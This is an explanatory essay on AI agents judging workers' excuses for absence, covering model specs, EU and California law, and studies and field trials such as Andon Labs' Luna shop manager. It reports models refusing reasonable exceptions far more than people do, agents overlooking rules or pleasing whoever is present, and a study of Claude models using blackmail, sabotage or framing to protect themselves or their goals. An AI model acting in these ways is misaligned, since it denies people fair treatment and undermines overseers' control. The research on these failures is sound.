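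If the policy doesn't cover a case, the agent should usually hold off on the penalty and *escalate*, which means passing the case to a human with the authority to decide it. This can create a lot of work. Suppose an employer expects 6,500 workers one day and 585 are absent, which is 9%, the rate Job&Talent reported for its Spanish sites. If one in ten of those absences falls outside the policy and each takes ten minutes to decide, the employer needs almost ten hours of human time a day, and overworked reviewers will soon approve whatever the agent suggests.

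The agent can refer fewer cases to a person by settling minor ones itself when the employer's wishes are obvious, such as when a worker forgot to clock in but packed 200 parcels. It can also group cases, because forty workers delayed by the same road closure need only one decision. A person should still see any case in which someone could lose their job or the excuse is new enough to set a precedent.

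Escalation also needs a suitable recipient and a deadline. If a dispatcher ordered a driver to keep driving through a tornado warning, her case should not go to that dispatcher. If nobody replies in time, the penalty should lapse. Managers could then excuse people by not replying, but the employer can correct that much more easily than the worker can.

### When the policy forbids exceptions

If a policy is lawful and clearly forbids exceptions, the agent should normally apply it, even to a worker stranded by a flood. It can still record the reason, tell the worker how to appeal, and let whoever is responsible for the policy know if, for example, thirty people got penalty points because of one closed road.

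This is uncomfortable, since a kind human manager might choose not to enter the points. But an agent that secretly waived penalties would be deceiving the employer and hiding the harm the policy does from the only people who can change it.

An agent's obedience should have limits. Dismissing a new employee for a hospital stay, for example, could be cruel without being illegal under family and medical leave law, because the employee may not yet qualify for leave. The agent can decline to issue the dismissal and leave it to a person. No attendance or delivery policy gives an agent the authority to order someone into danger.

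### Serving the employer while judging the worker

The agent works for one side of the dispute it is judging. Human supervisors do too, but the companies that make language models have written down how their models should handle divided duties.

Anthropic trains its Claude models on *Claude's Constitution* (Askell, Carlsmith and colleagues, 2026), which distinguishes *principals*, whose instructions the model should give weight to, from other people whose interests it should consider. A business that deploys the model is an *operator*, and a person who converses with it is normally a *user*. Both are principals. The model should treat an operator like a fairly trusted employer and follow its instructions without needing reasons, unless the instructions involve a serious ethical violation, such as breaking the law or seriously harming others.

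How well this protects a worker depends partly on how the employer sets up the agent. A worker who talks to the agent directly is probably a user. The employer may then limit what the agent helps with, but may not turn it against the worker's basic interests. The agent must be willing to tell the worker what it can't help with, and must not assist in clearly illegal actions against the worker.

If the agent only reads time records and reports to a manager, the same worker is a third party. The agent should still consider the worker's wellbeing, but the most relevant ground for disobeying the employer is now "significant harm to third parties". Dismissal surely counts as significant harm, but five points may not. So a worker the agent never contacts gets weaker protection than one it phones, even though the first has had less chance to explain.

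Askell and colleagues give the example of an airline that tells the model not to discuss the weather. The model should comply, because the airline plausibly wants to avoid seeming to predict delays. It should likewise follow an instruction not to discuss colleagues' absences. But it should not follow an instruction to avoid mentioning medical leave to a worker who has just described an operation, because withholding that information would damage the worker's interests.

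Under the constitution, when an operator did not anticipate a situation, the model should consider what the operator would most plausibly want, which is close to Aristotle's equity. The model should also be more wary of unverified messages that loosen its limits than of ones that tighten them. If a worker writes that HR has already approved an absence, the agent should therefore check with HR before treating it as approved.

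OpenAI's equivalent is the Model Spec, which it rewrote in October 2026 around five values, including faithfulness to human intent, minimizing harm, and care. Newsroom America's *OpenAI Updates Model Spec Around Five Core Values* (2026) reports that developers direct applications within boundaries OpenAI sets, and that care means attending to the circumstances of the people affected. Those people would include a worker who never speaks to the agent. OpenAI's *An updated Model Spec for more capable and beneficial AI* adds that models need good judgment in situations their instructions don't address.

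OpenAI's *Our approach to the Model Spec*, which predates the rewrite, describes benefiting humanity as the company's own goal, not one for models to pursue autonomously. Models should instead follow a *chain of command*, a ranking of instructions from OpenAI, developers and users. On unlawful orders, the February 2025 version of the Spec told models not to actively do things that violate the law, according to Mowshowitz's *On OpenAI's Model Spec 2.0*. Mowshowitz's *OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec* (2026) finds the latest version similar in philosophy and practice.

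Under either document, an agent should generally follow the employer within limits that the model's maker sets. Anthropic's document covers people who are not principals in more detail, and it lets the model refuse as a "transparent conscientious objector", which would be appropriate if a manager knowingly ordered an illegal penalty. But one of its main examples of a third party is the other side in a negotiation, to whom the model should be honest and considerate without representing their interests. A worker can't reject penalty points the way a negotiator can reject an offer, so an agent that decides cases also needs to be impartial. This is a hard case, and Mowshowitz complains that many of OpenAI's new examples have obvious answers and so teach little about hard cases.

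### What the law requires of automated decisions

In the European Union, Article 22 of the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) gives people the right not to be subject to a decision based solely on automated processing if it significantly affects them. This right doesn't apply if the decision is necessary for a contract, authorized by law or based on the person's explicit consent. A company that relies on a contract or consent must still let the person obtain human intervention, give their side and contest the decision.

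Companies can try to avoid Article 22 by adding a human reviewer. In April 2023 the Amsterdam Court of Appeal heard a case about drivers whose accounts Uber had deactivated for suspected fraud. Uber argued that its staff in Kraków had reviewed the cases, and a lower court had accepted this. The appeal court held that Uber had not shown that the review was much more than symbolic. The drivers had had no chance to speak to the reviewers. The ruling gave them the right to an explanation but did not restore their accounts. In a companion case, the court ordered Ola, another ride-hailing company, to disclose how it used fraud scores and earnings profiles.

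Later that year, the EU's Court of Justice held that a credit score can itself be an automated decision if lenders rely heavily on it. An AI manager that only recommends a dismissal, as the one in San Francisco did, could therefore fall under Article 22 in Europe if people nearly always followed its recommendations.

The EU's Platform Work Directive (2024) is stricter but covers only platform work, including work by self-employed drivers. A human must make any decision to restrict, suspend or close an account. The platform must give the worker written reasons by the day the decision takes effect and answer any request for a review within two weeks. Member states had until December 2, 2026 to put these rules into national law.

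The EU's AI Act treats systems that monitor workers or help decide on dismissals as high-risk. Employers will have to assign oversight to people with the training and authority to do it. These rules were due to take effect in August 2026, but an amending regulation postponed them, according to National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026). The new date is December 2, 2027, according to *Digital Omnibus on Artificial Intelligence* by AKOS, Slovenia's communications regulator.

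California took two attempts to pass a law on automated management. The first, the "No Robo Bosses Act", would have stopped employers from relying solely on automated systems to discipline or dismiss people. The legislature approved it in 2025, but Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it that October. The law firm Ogletree Deakins quotes his objection to "overly broad restrictions". Fisher Phillips' *California Governor Vetoes No Robo Bosses Act* reports that he also objected to notice requirements that covered even harmless scheduling software.

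Newsom signed a narrower bill, SB 947, on September 30, 2026. GovBuddy's *SB 947* (2026) shows that it again bars employers from relying solely on an automated system to discipline or dismiss someone. If an employer relies *primarily* on one, a human must corroborate the decision, and if they can't, the employer must disregard the system's output. The employee gets a notice with a human contact and can ask for a description of their own data. Employers also may not use such systems to predict and punish the exercise of legal rights, which should cover the heat walkout.

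The final law is weaker than it first looks. An earlier draft required an "independent investigation" by a human reviewer, according to a California Legislature analysis. The final version lets the reviewer corroborate the decision using the same data that produced it. The law creates no right of appeal, and the civil penalty is $500 per violation, although courts can add punitive damages. It is also unclear whether a basic points program counts as an automated decision system, since the definition requires a process derived from data analytics, statistical modeling, machine learning or AI.

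| Law | Who can use it | What a human must do | Applies from |
|---|---|---|---|
| GDPR, Article 22 | People facing significant automated decisions | Intervene if the person asks | 2018 |
| Platform Work Directive | Platform workers, including the self-employed | Decide on suspensions and answer requests for review | December 2026, through national law |
| AI Act | Workers whom high-risk systems manage or assess | Oversee the system | December 2027 |
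| California SB 947 | Employees in California | Corroborate decisions that rest mainly on the system | July 2027 |

### When human review is real

A reviewer needs enough time to do more than read the agent's summary. Someone with 60 cases in an eight-hour day has eight minutes for each, which may be enough to check a time card but is rarely enough to reach the worker and hear their side.

More time won't help a reviewer who has only the **information** the agent had. In *On AI, Newsom gives labor most of what it demanded* (Johnson, 2026), Nicolle Pillion, who answers patients' calls for Kaiser Permanente, says her hoarse voice has caused her trouble with software that scores her empathy. A reviewer who looked only at her scores could "corroborate" a warning without learning this, but would probably see the problem after listening to a few calls and speaking to her. CDF Labor Law's *Robots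 Can Recommend, But Real People Must Pull the Trigger* (2026) says reviewers in California will need to examine evidence such as personnel files and witness interviews. The statute lists these only as options, but employers would be wise to follow the advice.

The reviewer also needs the power to overturn the decision. Call-centre staff who can only read out the agent's reasons are not reviewing the decision. The Platform Work Directive requires overseers to have the authority to override automated decisions, and protects them from dismissal or discipline for using it. That protection matters because a reviewer whose bonus depends on agreeing with the software has little real power. An employer can test its reviewers by occasionally giving them recommendations it knows to be wrong. If they approve 19 out of 20, they are not properly reviewing the recommendations.

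Finally, the penalty should **pause during an appeal**, though none of the four laws generally requires this. Pausing attendance points hardly burdens the employer, so there is little reason not to. A driver accused of being drunk should stay off the road during the appeal, but the company could pay for the lost time if it clears the driver.

Individual appeals do little to fix a bad rule, since each one corrects a single case. University of Colorado Boulder's *The rise of the bot boss* describes a study in *MIS Quarterly* (January 2026) of people who changed the system itself. Jason Thatcher and four colleagues analysed weeks of public debate about ClueBot, a program that began removing vandalism from Wikipedia in 2010. It caught about 70% of the edits identified as vandalism, but it could also overrule honest contributors. Contributors couldn't alter the bot, so they took their objections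 to the committee that decided what it was allowed to do, and the committee took them to the developers. The developers refined the bot's rules, limited its authority and created formal ways to challenge its decisions, and error rates fell over time.

This is a single case, and Wikipedia's contributors had advantages that most workers lack. They were volunteers who could leave without losing pay, the debate took place in public during the bot's approval process, and a wrongly removed edit is easy to restore. The committee mattered most because it could tell the developers what the bot was not allowed to do. Few American warehouses have anything similar unless a union has negotiated it. In Germany, an employer whose staff have elected a works council generally needs the council's agreement before introducing technology that can monitor them. Workers there can therefore bargain, before an agent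 issues its first penalty, over which excuses it must accept.

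## How language models judge exceptions

A works council can bargain over which excuses an agent must accept, but how the agent treats an excuse also depends on the language model that runs it. Two kinds of test of how models treat exceptions had opposite results. Models refused exceptions that most people would grant in short written cases, but allowed almost everything when a company let them manage real staff for months. Differences between models can't fully explain this, because OpenAI's GPT-4o was strict in the written cases but mostly lenient when the company gave it the hardest decision its AI managers had faced.

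### One cent over the limit

*Teaching AI to Handle Exceptions* (DosSantos DiSorbo, Ju and Aral, 2026) compares language models with people on ten cases. Each case has a rule, a situation that calls for breaking it, and six versions that differ in one detail. In one case, a shopper is buying flour for a friend's birthday cake. The friend said not to pay more than $10, but the cheapest flour costs $10.01, $10.25, $11, $15, $20 or $25, depending on the version.

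In December 2024 the researchers recruited 303 Americans online, showed each of them one randomly chosen version of every case, and asked for a yes-or-no answer and a reason. They gave all 60 versions to 13 models from OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Meta, including GPT-4o, Claude Opus 4 and Gemini 2.5 Pro. They repeated each version between five and 1,000 times, depending largely on the model's running cost.

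Most people granted an exception when the breach was tiny or the reason was good:

| Case | Rule | People who granted the exception |
|---|---|---|
| The flour costs $10.01 | Pay no more than $10 | 92.3% |
| Someone has fainted beyond a red light, and the road is empty | Wait for green | 83.3% |
| A family has an income of $151 a month | Food stamps today only for incomes up to $150 | 79.1% |
| A shirt was torn when the customer received it | Returns only in original condition | 72.7% |
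| A customer lives 10.01 miles from the pizza shop | Deliver within 10 miles | 59.6% |

The models refused in almost every version. People refused significantly less often than OpenAI's models in all 60 versions, Anthropic's Claude models in 58, Meta's Llama models in 55 and Google's Gemini models in 48. Only about 50 people saw each version, so the percentages in the table are rough. The true figure for the pizza could be from about 46% to 74%. But the gap between people and models is usually much wider than this margin of error.

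People also considered how large the violation was. Nine in ten refused to deliver a pizza 15 miles outside the delivery area, while most agreed when the customer lived about 50 feet outside it. The models tended to refuse regardless of the distance.

DosSantos DiSorbo and colleagues attribute this to a "mechanistic interpretation of policies" that puts compliance ahead of context, but that phrase describes the pattern more than it explains it. They also quote the AI researcher Andrej Karpathy, who complained that training leaves models "mortally terrified of exceptions". Karpathy was talking about software development, where an exception is an error that interrupts a program, so his remark is weak evidence about the flour case.

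GPT-4o kept refusing in the one-cent case, whichever kind of ethical reasoning the researchers told it to use. It said the friend might be upset when told to judge by consequences, cited a duty to follow the friend's instruction when told to reason from duties, and appealed to integrity when asked about virtues. A supervising agent may likewise give a worker a thoughtful explanation for a refusal it would have issued anyway, so the explanation is weak evidence that the agent weighed the excuse.

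Making GPT-4o-mini reason step by step only slightly reduced the average difference between its refusal rates and people's, from 45.3 percentage points to 40.6. Retraining models on people's answers worked considerably better.

### What the flour experiment leaves open

The experiment probably makes the models look somewhat stricter than they would be at work, because they had to answer yes or no, while a real shopper could phone the friend. One of GPT-4o's refusals ended with advice to tell the friend about the price, which would count as escalation in a workplace.

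The researchers also set ten of the 13 models to give their likeliest answer every time. A model that leans only slightly towards refusing will then refuse in nearly every run, while a group of people who lean the same way will split. This exaggerates the gap between models and people, but it doesn't explain why the models leaned towards refusal. In a workplace where two in five supervisors would refuse an excuse, a worker's chances depend on who is on duty. A model on this setting gives everyone with the same story the same answer, which is an improvement only if the answer is right.

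The majority's answer isn't always the right standard either. American law sets an income limit like the one in the food-stamps case, and a welfare counsellor has no authority to change it. The four in five people who approved the benefits were being kind, but they used a power that a real counsellor lacks. An agent that refused the benefits and told the family how to get help in the meantime would arguably do better than most of those people.

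The experiment's largest limitation for attendance is that seven of its ten cases vary only the size of the breach. The closest attendance equivalent is a worker who clocks in at 6:01. The other three cases vary the reason: who wants to phone an executive after hours, why an airline passenger needs to change a cheap ticket, and what has happened to the person on the pavement. The experiment therefore mostly measures whether a model will bend a limit, and much less whether it can tell a good excuse from a bad one.

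Across the different companies' models, the red light and the damaged shirt drew the most flexible answers. Both violations have a strong defence, since running the light may be necessary to help someone and the customer didn't cause the damage. Buying the flour at $10.01 has no defence, only a sensible guess about what the friend meant. The models may therefore respond to reasons better than the headline result suggests. All 13 models date from 2025 or earlier, so their exact refusal rates are a poor guide to current models.

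### Models do grasp what rules are for

Later experiments suggest that models notice more than a rule's wording, which counts against one possible explanation for the refusals. *Evidence of Concept Mastery in Large Language Models* (Nunes, Almeida and Flanagan, 2026) tested models on cases in which a rule's text and purpose conflict, including versions of the "no dogs" rule that Schauer discusses.

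One example from the study is an apartment rule against shoes, meant to keep the floor clean. A visitor in dirty boots violates both the rule's text and its purpose. A visitor in brand-new shoes violates only the text, and one with filthy bare feet violates only the purpose. In the first experiment, 115 people and four models, including GPT-4o and Claude 3 Opus, rated from 1 to 7 how strongly they agreed that someone had broken the rule.

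A rule's text and purpose both affected every model's ratings, as they did people's. To check that the models weren't repeating published results, the researchers wrote new stories that appeared only after the models' training data ended. People unexpectedly relied on the text slightly less in the new stories than in the old ones, and so did all four models. In a follow-up with four newer and cheaper models, the correlation between a model's average ratings and people's was typically about 0.91, where 1 would be perfect agreement.

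Language models were much worse at this in 2022, when Jin and colleagues asked them to predict whether people would allow someone to break a rule, for instance by cutting in line. According to DosSantos DiSorbo and colleagues, those models did barely better than chance and often gave the same prediction for every case.

The models in the newer experiments still favoured a rule's text over its purpose. In the published stories, a violation of the text raised people's ratings by about 3.1 points and the four models' ratings by 3.1 to 4.2. A separate experiment asked for yes-or-no answers. When someone had violated only the text, Claude 3 Opus answered in 89% to 98% of cases that they had broken the rule, depending on whether the instructions mentioned a time limit or a pause for thought. When someone had violated only the purpose, it gave that answer in 18% to 24% of cases. An agent that judged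 this way would rightly be slow to punish people who had kept to the wording of a rule, but it would also treat nearly every harmless breach as a violation.

The last experiment tested five models available in July 2026, including GPT-5.5 and Claude Sonnet 5, and varied how much they reasoned before answering. All five models' judgments depended on both the rule's text and its purpose, but more reasoning clearly changed the judgments of only two. With Sonnet 5, violating the text raised the share of "broke the rule" answers by about 79 percentage points at the lowest reasoning setting and 69 at the highest. An employer that pays for more reasoning may therefore get a slightly less literal agent, or no change.

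These results conflict less with the flour experiment than they seem to, because the two studies asked different questions. Nunes and colleagues asked whether someone broke a rule, while DosSantos DiSorbo and colleagues mostly asked whether to allow the breach. A restaurant manager can agree that a guide dog breaks the "no dogs" rule and still seat its owner. A model can likewise judge that new shoes won't harm the floor and still refuse to let anyone wear them. An employer that wants to know whether its agent will accept excuses should therefore test the agent's decisions as well as its understanding of the policy.

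### A model in the judge's place

*Judge AI* (2025), by Eric Posner and Shivam Saran, describes another form of strictness. They gave GPT-4o an appeal in a war-crimes case that 31 American federal judges had decided in an earlier experiment. Some versions portrayed the defendant sympathetically, and some had a precedent that favored one side. GPT-4o followed the precedent however the defendant was portrayed, whereas the judges were swayed by the portrayal and not by the precedent. Changing GPT-4o's instructions did not make it decide more like the judges.

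The model's strictness is easier to defend here because the defendant's appealing qualities had no bearing on the legal question. A supervising agent that behaved the same way would not favor a charming worker over a curt one, which would answer one of the main complaints about managers' discretion. But it might dismiss a fact as an appeal for sympathy when the fact is the excuse itself. In the flour study's airline case, for example, a passenger's father is entering a hospice, which is sad but is also why the passenger wants to fly home early.

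### Two managers that approved everything

In April 2026 Andon Labs, an AI research startup, put an agent called Luna in charge of a small shop in San Francisco. According to The Star's *A real-life Terminator* (2026), the company wanted to learn whether Luna could run a real business with minimal human help, and gave it a credit card and internet access. Luna hired two full-time workers. Fortune (2026) reported that Andon Labs formally employs them, with guaranteed pay and full legal protections. A second agent, Mona, manages a café in Stockholm.

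Luna and Mona approved all 26 leave requests they received, according to TechFeed, a Japanese technology site summarizing an article in The Decoder. They also gave no warnings for 27 unexcused late arrivals. The commentary newsletter LobsterBlog adds that seven of the leave requests came with less than 48 hours' notice and left the shop closed.

Accounts conflict on whether Mona also overlooked some leave requests. If it did, its perfect approval rate covers only the requests it answered. A worker who gets no answer must either come in or risk a no-show, so an agent can treat that worker badly even if every decision it makes is generous.

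Luna's approvals didn't always protect workers, because an agent that agrees to everything is also lenient about the rules that bind the employer. Luna approved a seven-day working week, which may have broken California labor law, since the state can require extra pay for a seventh day in a row.

Ynetnews' *AI agent put in charge of human workers* reports that the shop's balance fell from $100,000 to $61,200 and that Andon Labs' chief executive blamed Luna's lenient management. Wages, rent and stock could use up that much in a few months under any manager, so the loss doesn't show how much leniency cost the shop. Both agents also made many mistakes that had nothing to do with excuses. Willison's (2026) *Our AI started a cafe in Stockholm* repeats a story that Mona ordered 120 eggs for a café with no stove.

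### The worker who was late for 17 shifts

The best-documented case is the dismissal of the San Francisco shop worker who was late for 17 of 23 shifts. Six days before hiring this worker, Luna had written a staff handbook that required a formal warning after three unexcused late arrivals within 30 days, and dismissal if the lateness continued.

The worker was on time for only six shifts, so the third late arrival must have come by the ninth shift. Once, when working alone, the worker opened the shop 68 minutes late. TechFeed reports that Luna formally recorded six of the late arrivals and let the other 11 pass without comment. The worker had also bought snacks with the company card, ignored instructions and left the shop floor without permission.

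Some employers would tolerate this much lateness. If every late arrival was between 15 minutes and two hours, SHRM's sample policy would have required dismissal after the seventh, but Target's system would have given the worker only 4¼ points for all 17, enough for a talk with the supervisor. Luna's mistake was neither applying its own rule nor deciding to waive it. The handbook had dropped out of Luna's working memory, the limited amount of text that a model can consider at one time.

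Staff at Andon Labs then told Luna to search its stored records for the handbook and the grounds for dismissal. Luna found the rule and recommended a mild response. A researcher pointed out that there had already been several formal conversations and a written warning. Luna then went through the whole history and recommended dismissal, with a final written warning and a two-week improvement plan as an alternative. People at the company reviewed the recommendation and carried out the dismissal.

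Sources disagree about what that first, mild response was, and the difference matters. TechFeed describes it as a verbal caution, which would be less than the handbook required, even though Luna had now seen the handbook. Ynetnews, LobsterBlog and MENA Startup Digest's *Andon Labs AI Agent Recommends First Employee Firing at San Francisco Store* all describe a formal warning, which is the handbook's first step. If they are right, Luna applied the rule almost exactly as soon as it saw it, and moved to the second step when it learned that the first had already happened.

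In LobsterBlog's less flattering account, Luna recommended dismissal only after the manager had made clear that this was the desired outcome. Even in TechFeed's version, the request to look for grounds for dismissal was leading. The company's review of Luna's recommendation was therefore a weak safeguard, because the reviewers were partly checking a suggestion that had come from the company itself.

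### Where the reports disagree

Reports also conflict on whether the worker got any warnings about the lateness. Pandey wrote that Luna had issued repeated warnings, while Goryachev (2026) wrote in *The AI Manager Wrote the Rule* that it had issued none. MENA Startup Digest mentions repeated warnings and extra training without identifying who gave them.

These accounts can be partly reconciled. The researcher's reminder implies that a written warning existed, but it may have come from a human or concerned something else, such as the company card. Or Luna may have given the warning and later lost track of it. It is unclear from the sources which happened. The difference matters to the worker, because someone who has been late a dozen times without comment can reasonably conclude that nobody minds. An employer that has ignored a rule for weeks should give a clear warning before enforcing it,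 whoever was responsible for ignoring it.

Sources also disagree about which model Luna ran on. *Claude Was Put in Charge of Human Workers—and Fired One* (Perrigo, 2026) identifies it as Anthropic's Claude. The Next Web's *The AI store manager fired its first human* specifies Claude Sonnet 4.6, and TechFeed specifies Claude Opus 4.8. In April, OECD's *AI Store Manager Lies, Surveils Workers, and Makes Erroneous Decisions* (2026) described Luna as running on models from both Anthropic and Google. The company may have changed models during the experiment, in which case one model may have written the handbook and another overlooked it.

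### Replaying the decision with other models

Andon Labs gave the dismissal case to seven models, three times each. Four recommended dismissal every time, and TechFeed reports that the more capable models did so more consistently. But OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Terra never recommended it, and Andon Labs didn't explain why. After a user on X predicted that GPT-4o wouldn't dismiss the worker either, Andon Labs tested that model too, and it recommended dismissal in 20% of runs.

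Three runs are very few, since a model that recommends dismissal only 37% of the time will still do so three times in a row about once in 20 tries. Still, the replays show that the choice of model can determine whether someone keeps a job, even when the facts are identical. It is unclear from the replays which models were right, because the handbook supported dismissal but left open whether the late arrivals were unexcused.

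A replay also starts after someone has noticed the problem, so it doesn't test the earlier steps of recording each late arrival and connecting it to a rule. Luna had the most trouble with those steps, and a model that gives an excellent answer to the final question might have missed them too.

The search for a replacement went similarly. One applicant had changed jobs often, but the models treated this as broad experience and recommended hiring them in all 21 replays. When Andon Labs reminded the models of the problems with the previous worker, they recommended checking references first in 18 of 21 replays. Luna couldn't reach any of the applicant's references, but it arranged a paid trial shift anyway and again recommended hiring them, as the models did in 17 of 21 replays. The company finally required one confirmed reference, and the applicant wasn't hired because nobody confirmed one.

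### Forgiving everyone is not recognizing excuses

The evidence points more towards inattention than leniency, which would mean that Luna considered the worker's lateness and chose to overlook it. TechFeed lists the late arrivals, the purchases and the ignored instructions in detail, but mentions no reason for the lateness and no attempt by Luna to ask for one. An employee told Pirate Wires (2026) that Luna was "a damn near non-entity" and that the job was the easiest he had ever had.

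The same inattention that let one person arrive late also made the shop rigid with customers. In June, two doctors who study digital psychiatry tried to buy a mug while Luna was offline. The Next Web reports that the human employee couldn't take cash or a card because nobody had authorized it, and that the purchase took about two weeks of emails.

The leave requests provide no better evidence of judgment. Real emergencies such as appendicitis rarely allow 48 hours' notice, so short notice alone doesn't show that a request should have been refused. All seven approvals that closed the shop could have been correct, and some may have been legally required. Without the reasons for the requests, nobody can tell how many approvals were mistakes. Luna and Mona could have produced the same record of 26 approvals and no refusals by weighing each request carefully or by reading only the dates.

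An agent recognizes excuses only if its decision changes when the excuse changes. The people in the flour experiment passed a version of this test, because they refused more often when the breach was larger or the reason was weaker. The models that failed either refused nearly everything, as most of them did, or approved everything, as Luna and Mona did.

### Why the results point in opposite directions

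The two kinds of evidence differ in several ways at once, and each difference could account for part of the contrast:

| | Written cases | Luna and Mona |
|---|---|---|
| Where was the rule? | In the same message as the question | In Luna's case, in a handbook outside its working memory |
| Who wanted the exception? | A person in a story | Real staff, who could answer back |
| What happened if the agent did nothing? | It usually refused the exception | It let the lateness pass |
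| How long did it last? | One answer | Months |

The best-supported explanation is **whether the rule was in view**. The written cases state the limit a sentence or two before the question. Luna ignored its rule when it couldn't reach the handbook, and recommended a penalty after staff made it look at the handbook. The hiring case also fits, because a requirement for references worked only when the company stated it as a condition. But this explanation can't account for GPT-4o, which recommended dismissal in only a minority of replays even though the replayed case was about enforcing the handbook.

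An agent needs to remember the worker's record as well as the rule. One late arrival is minor, so an agent without a running total will treat each one as the first and reasonably overlook it, even when there have been 17. An ordinary points program keeps this count much better than Luna did.

**The length of the relationship** is a less convincing explanation, because the job applicant was a stranger and the models were just as generous to them in all 21 initial replays. An agent could still plausibly become more lenient with people it deals with every day, and DosSantos DiSorbo and colleagues acknowledge that their one-off questions may not predict how models behave in longer exchanges.

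Earlier reports describe an **eagerness to please** in language models. In an earlier shop experiment with Andon Labs, Anthropic found that its own employees could goad an AI shopkeeper into selling them tungsten cubes at a substantial loss. Andon Labs' *Safety Report August 2025* (2025) describes AI agents running vending machines that regularly put pleasing customers ahead of profit. Critics had also accused GPT-4o of agreeing with users too readily, which fits its reluctance to dismiss anyone.

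Luna's leniency may differ from GPT-4o's refusal of almost every request in the flour experiment because the models were pleasing different people. In the flour experiment, the clearest wish in the message is the friend's instruction not to spend more than $10. When a worker asks Luna for Friday off, the clearest wish is the worker's, because the employer isn't part of the conversation. When Andon Labs' staff stepped in, Luna's recommendations moved towards what they seemed to want. A model could therefore be strict with an absent worker and lenient with one who is present.

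That last shift may have been a reasonable response to new information. The staff gave Luna new facts as well as a hint, and a good manager would also become stricter on learning of an earlier written warning. Giving a model the same facts in a neutral file, with no sign of what anyone wanted, would help separate the effect of the facts from the effect of the hint.

A preference for doing nothing might also contribute, though neither study tested it. In most of the written cases, refusing means doing nothing, so the shopper doesn't buy the flour and the driver stays at the light. In the shop, doing nothing means nobody gets a warning. An agent with this preference would look strict in the written cases and lenient in the shop. The preference doesn't explain the leave requests, which Luna and Mona had to actively approve.

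An employer can fix Luna's most obvious faults with ordinary software that counts late arrivals and gives the model the rule and the worker's full record before each decision. But that would recreate the conditions of the flour experiment, in which a model is given a clear limit and a clear breach and must answer. An agent that forgave 17 late arrivals could then start penalizing people for being one minute late. The employer should therefore also give the agent the permitted exceptions and the worker's own explanation, and let it ask a question or escalate the case instead of forcing a yes or no.

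## Training models to recognize valid excuses

Giving an agent the permitted exceptions and the worker's explanation helps only if its model can weigh them. Developers can try to improve the agent's decisions by changing its instructions, training the model further, or moving some of the decisions into ordinary code. The evidence on these methods comes mostly from tests about shopping, airline bookings and fictional blackmail, so applying it to attendance involves some guesswork.

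### Learning from people's decisions

In the flour experiment, neither ethical frameworks nor step-by-step reasoning made the models much less strict. With step-by-step reasoning, GPT-4o-mini's refusal rates still differed significantly from people's in 51 of the 60 versions.

DosSantos DiSorbo and colleagues then tried *supervised fine-tuning*, which means training an existing model further on questions paired with the desired answers. They used their human participants' answers as the examples. Some models learned only from "yes" or "no", while others also learned from the participant's short explanation, such as that the customer wasn't to blame for the torn shirt. Each model trained on a single scenario. The table shows how far the refusal rates were from people's, in percentage points, on average:

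| | GPT-4o | Gemini 2.5 Flash |
|---|---|---|
| Before fine-tuning | 42.6 | 37.4 |
| Trained on yes-or-no answers | 29.3 | 16.2 |
| Trained on answers with explanations | 15.9 | 21.9 |
| Trained on explanations, tested on other scenarios | 23.6 | 15.8 |

GPT-4o learned far more from answers with explanations than from bare answers, even though it was trained on only 50 explained answers per scenario and 303 bare ones. Gemini was trained on 303 of each and learned slightly more from the bare answers. The researchers call explanations "critical", but their results support this only for GPT-4o. The GPT-4o comparison is also imperfect, because the two training methods covered slightly different sets of scenarios.

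The bottom row matters most to an employer because workers will give reasons that no training set contains. A GPT-4o model trained on one scenario closed a little under half of the gap on the others. Gemini did better, though oddly it matched people more closely on unfamiliar scenarios than on the ones it had trained on. Combining several models' results may have let one model's strictness offset another's leniency.

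A model could also match people's answers more closely just by saying yes more often. To rule this out, the researchers shuffled the six versions of each case into every possible order and compared the refusal rates again. No shuffled order matched people's answers as well as the real one, so the models had learned to refuse larger breaches more often. But most of the scenarios vary only the size of the breach, so this is weaker evidence that the models learned to distinguish good reasons from bad ones.

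Matching people's refusal rates is also a questionable goal for an agent that decides individual cases. If 60% of people would excuse something, a model can match that rate by excusing a random 60% of the workers who report it. When set to always give their most likely answer, the fine-tuned models generally refused a given version every time or never. This treats workers with the same excuse alike but hides how close the decision was.

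Employers who want to train an agent on floods and medical emergencies could also have their training data rejected. OpenAI's fine-tuning service rejected several of the training sets, including the yes-or-no answers about running a red light to help someone. OpenAI did not say which examples were at fault, but the researchers suspect that the physical danger was the problem.

### Teaching the reasons

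Anthropic's *Teaching Claude Why* (Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues, 2026) provides stronger evidence for teaching reasons, though in a different setting. It describes attempts to stop older Claude models from misbehaving in fictional dilemmas where an AI could protect itself or its goal through blackmail, sabotage or framing someone for a crime. Training Claude Sonnet 4 on about 10,000 examples of an AI behaving well in similar dilemmas lowered its rate of misbehavior only from 22% to 15%. When the examples also showed the AI explaining its values, the rate fell to about 3%.

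A much smaller set of examples worked equally well, although it looked nothing like the test. In these "difficult advice" conversations, a person faces the dilemma and the model advises them. Claude drafted the conversations, then rewrote each answer while consulting the relevant section of its constitution. Without the rewriting step, the misbehavior rate was 19% instead of about 1%. In a broader audit, the model trained on this set also did better than models trained on imitations of the test.

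The equivalent for excuses would be conversations in which a manager asks for advice. The manager might write that a good worker has missed a second Monday and that the handbook requires a warning. A good answer would explain why the manager should ask about the reason first, what the law may protect, and when a warning would be fair. A model trained on such advice might also judge well when it supervises people itself. Kutasov and colleagues did not test anything like this, and refusing to blackmail someone is a much clearer choice than deciding whether a flooded road excuses a worker for failing to call in.

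Models trained on the same decisions can learn different lessons, depending on the reasons they were given for those decisions. In *Model Spec Midtraining*, Li, Wichers and colleagues (2026) first trained two copies of a small model on documents explaining a set of cheese preferences, such as cream cheese over Brie. One copy's documents explained the preferences by affordability, and the other's by a liking for American things. They then trained both copies on identical statements of these preferences. The first copy went on to prefer cheaper art and transport, while the second gave more pro-American political opinions.

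An employer's records can be ambiguous about what makes an excuse valid. If every worker whom managers excused last year had a doctor's note, a model trained on those decisions could learn to excuse people who were too ill to work, or to excuse people who had a note. Both rules fit the records, but only the first would excuse a sick worker who doesn't have a note yet.

Li and colleagues also compared ways of writing rules. To five rules for an AI's conduct, they added either explanations of each rule or more detailed subrules of the same total length. Both additions improved the models' behavior, but explanations were more effective at preventing what the researchers call policy misuse, in which a model reinterprets its own safety rules to justify doing harm. In one model, the rate of misuse fell from 20% to 2% with explanations and to 12% with subrules. A supervising agent might make a similar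 mistake by citing a rule about reliability to justify giving points to a worker who is in hospital. A handbook that explains that the points exist to discourage avoidable absences should make this mistake less likely.

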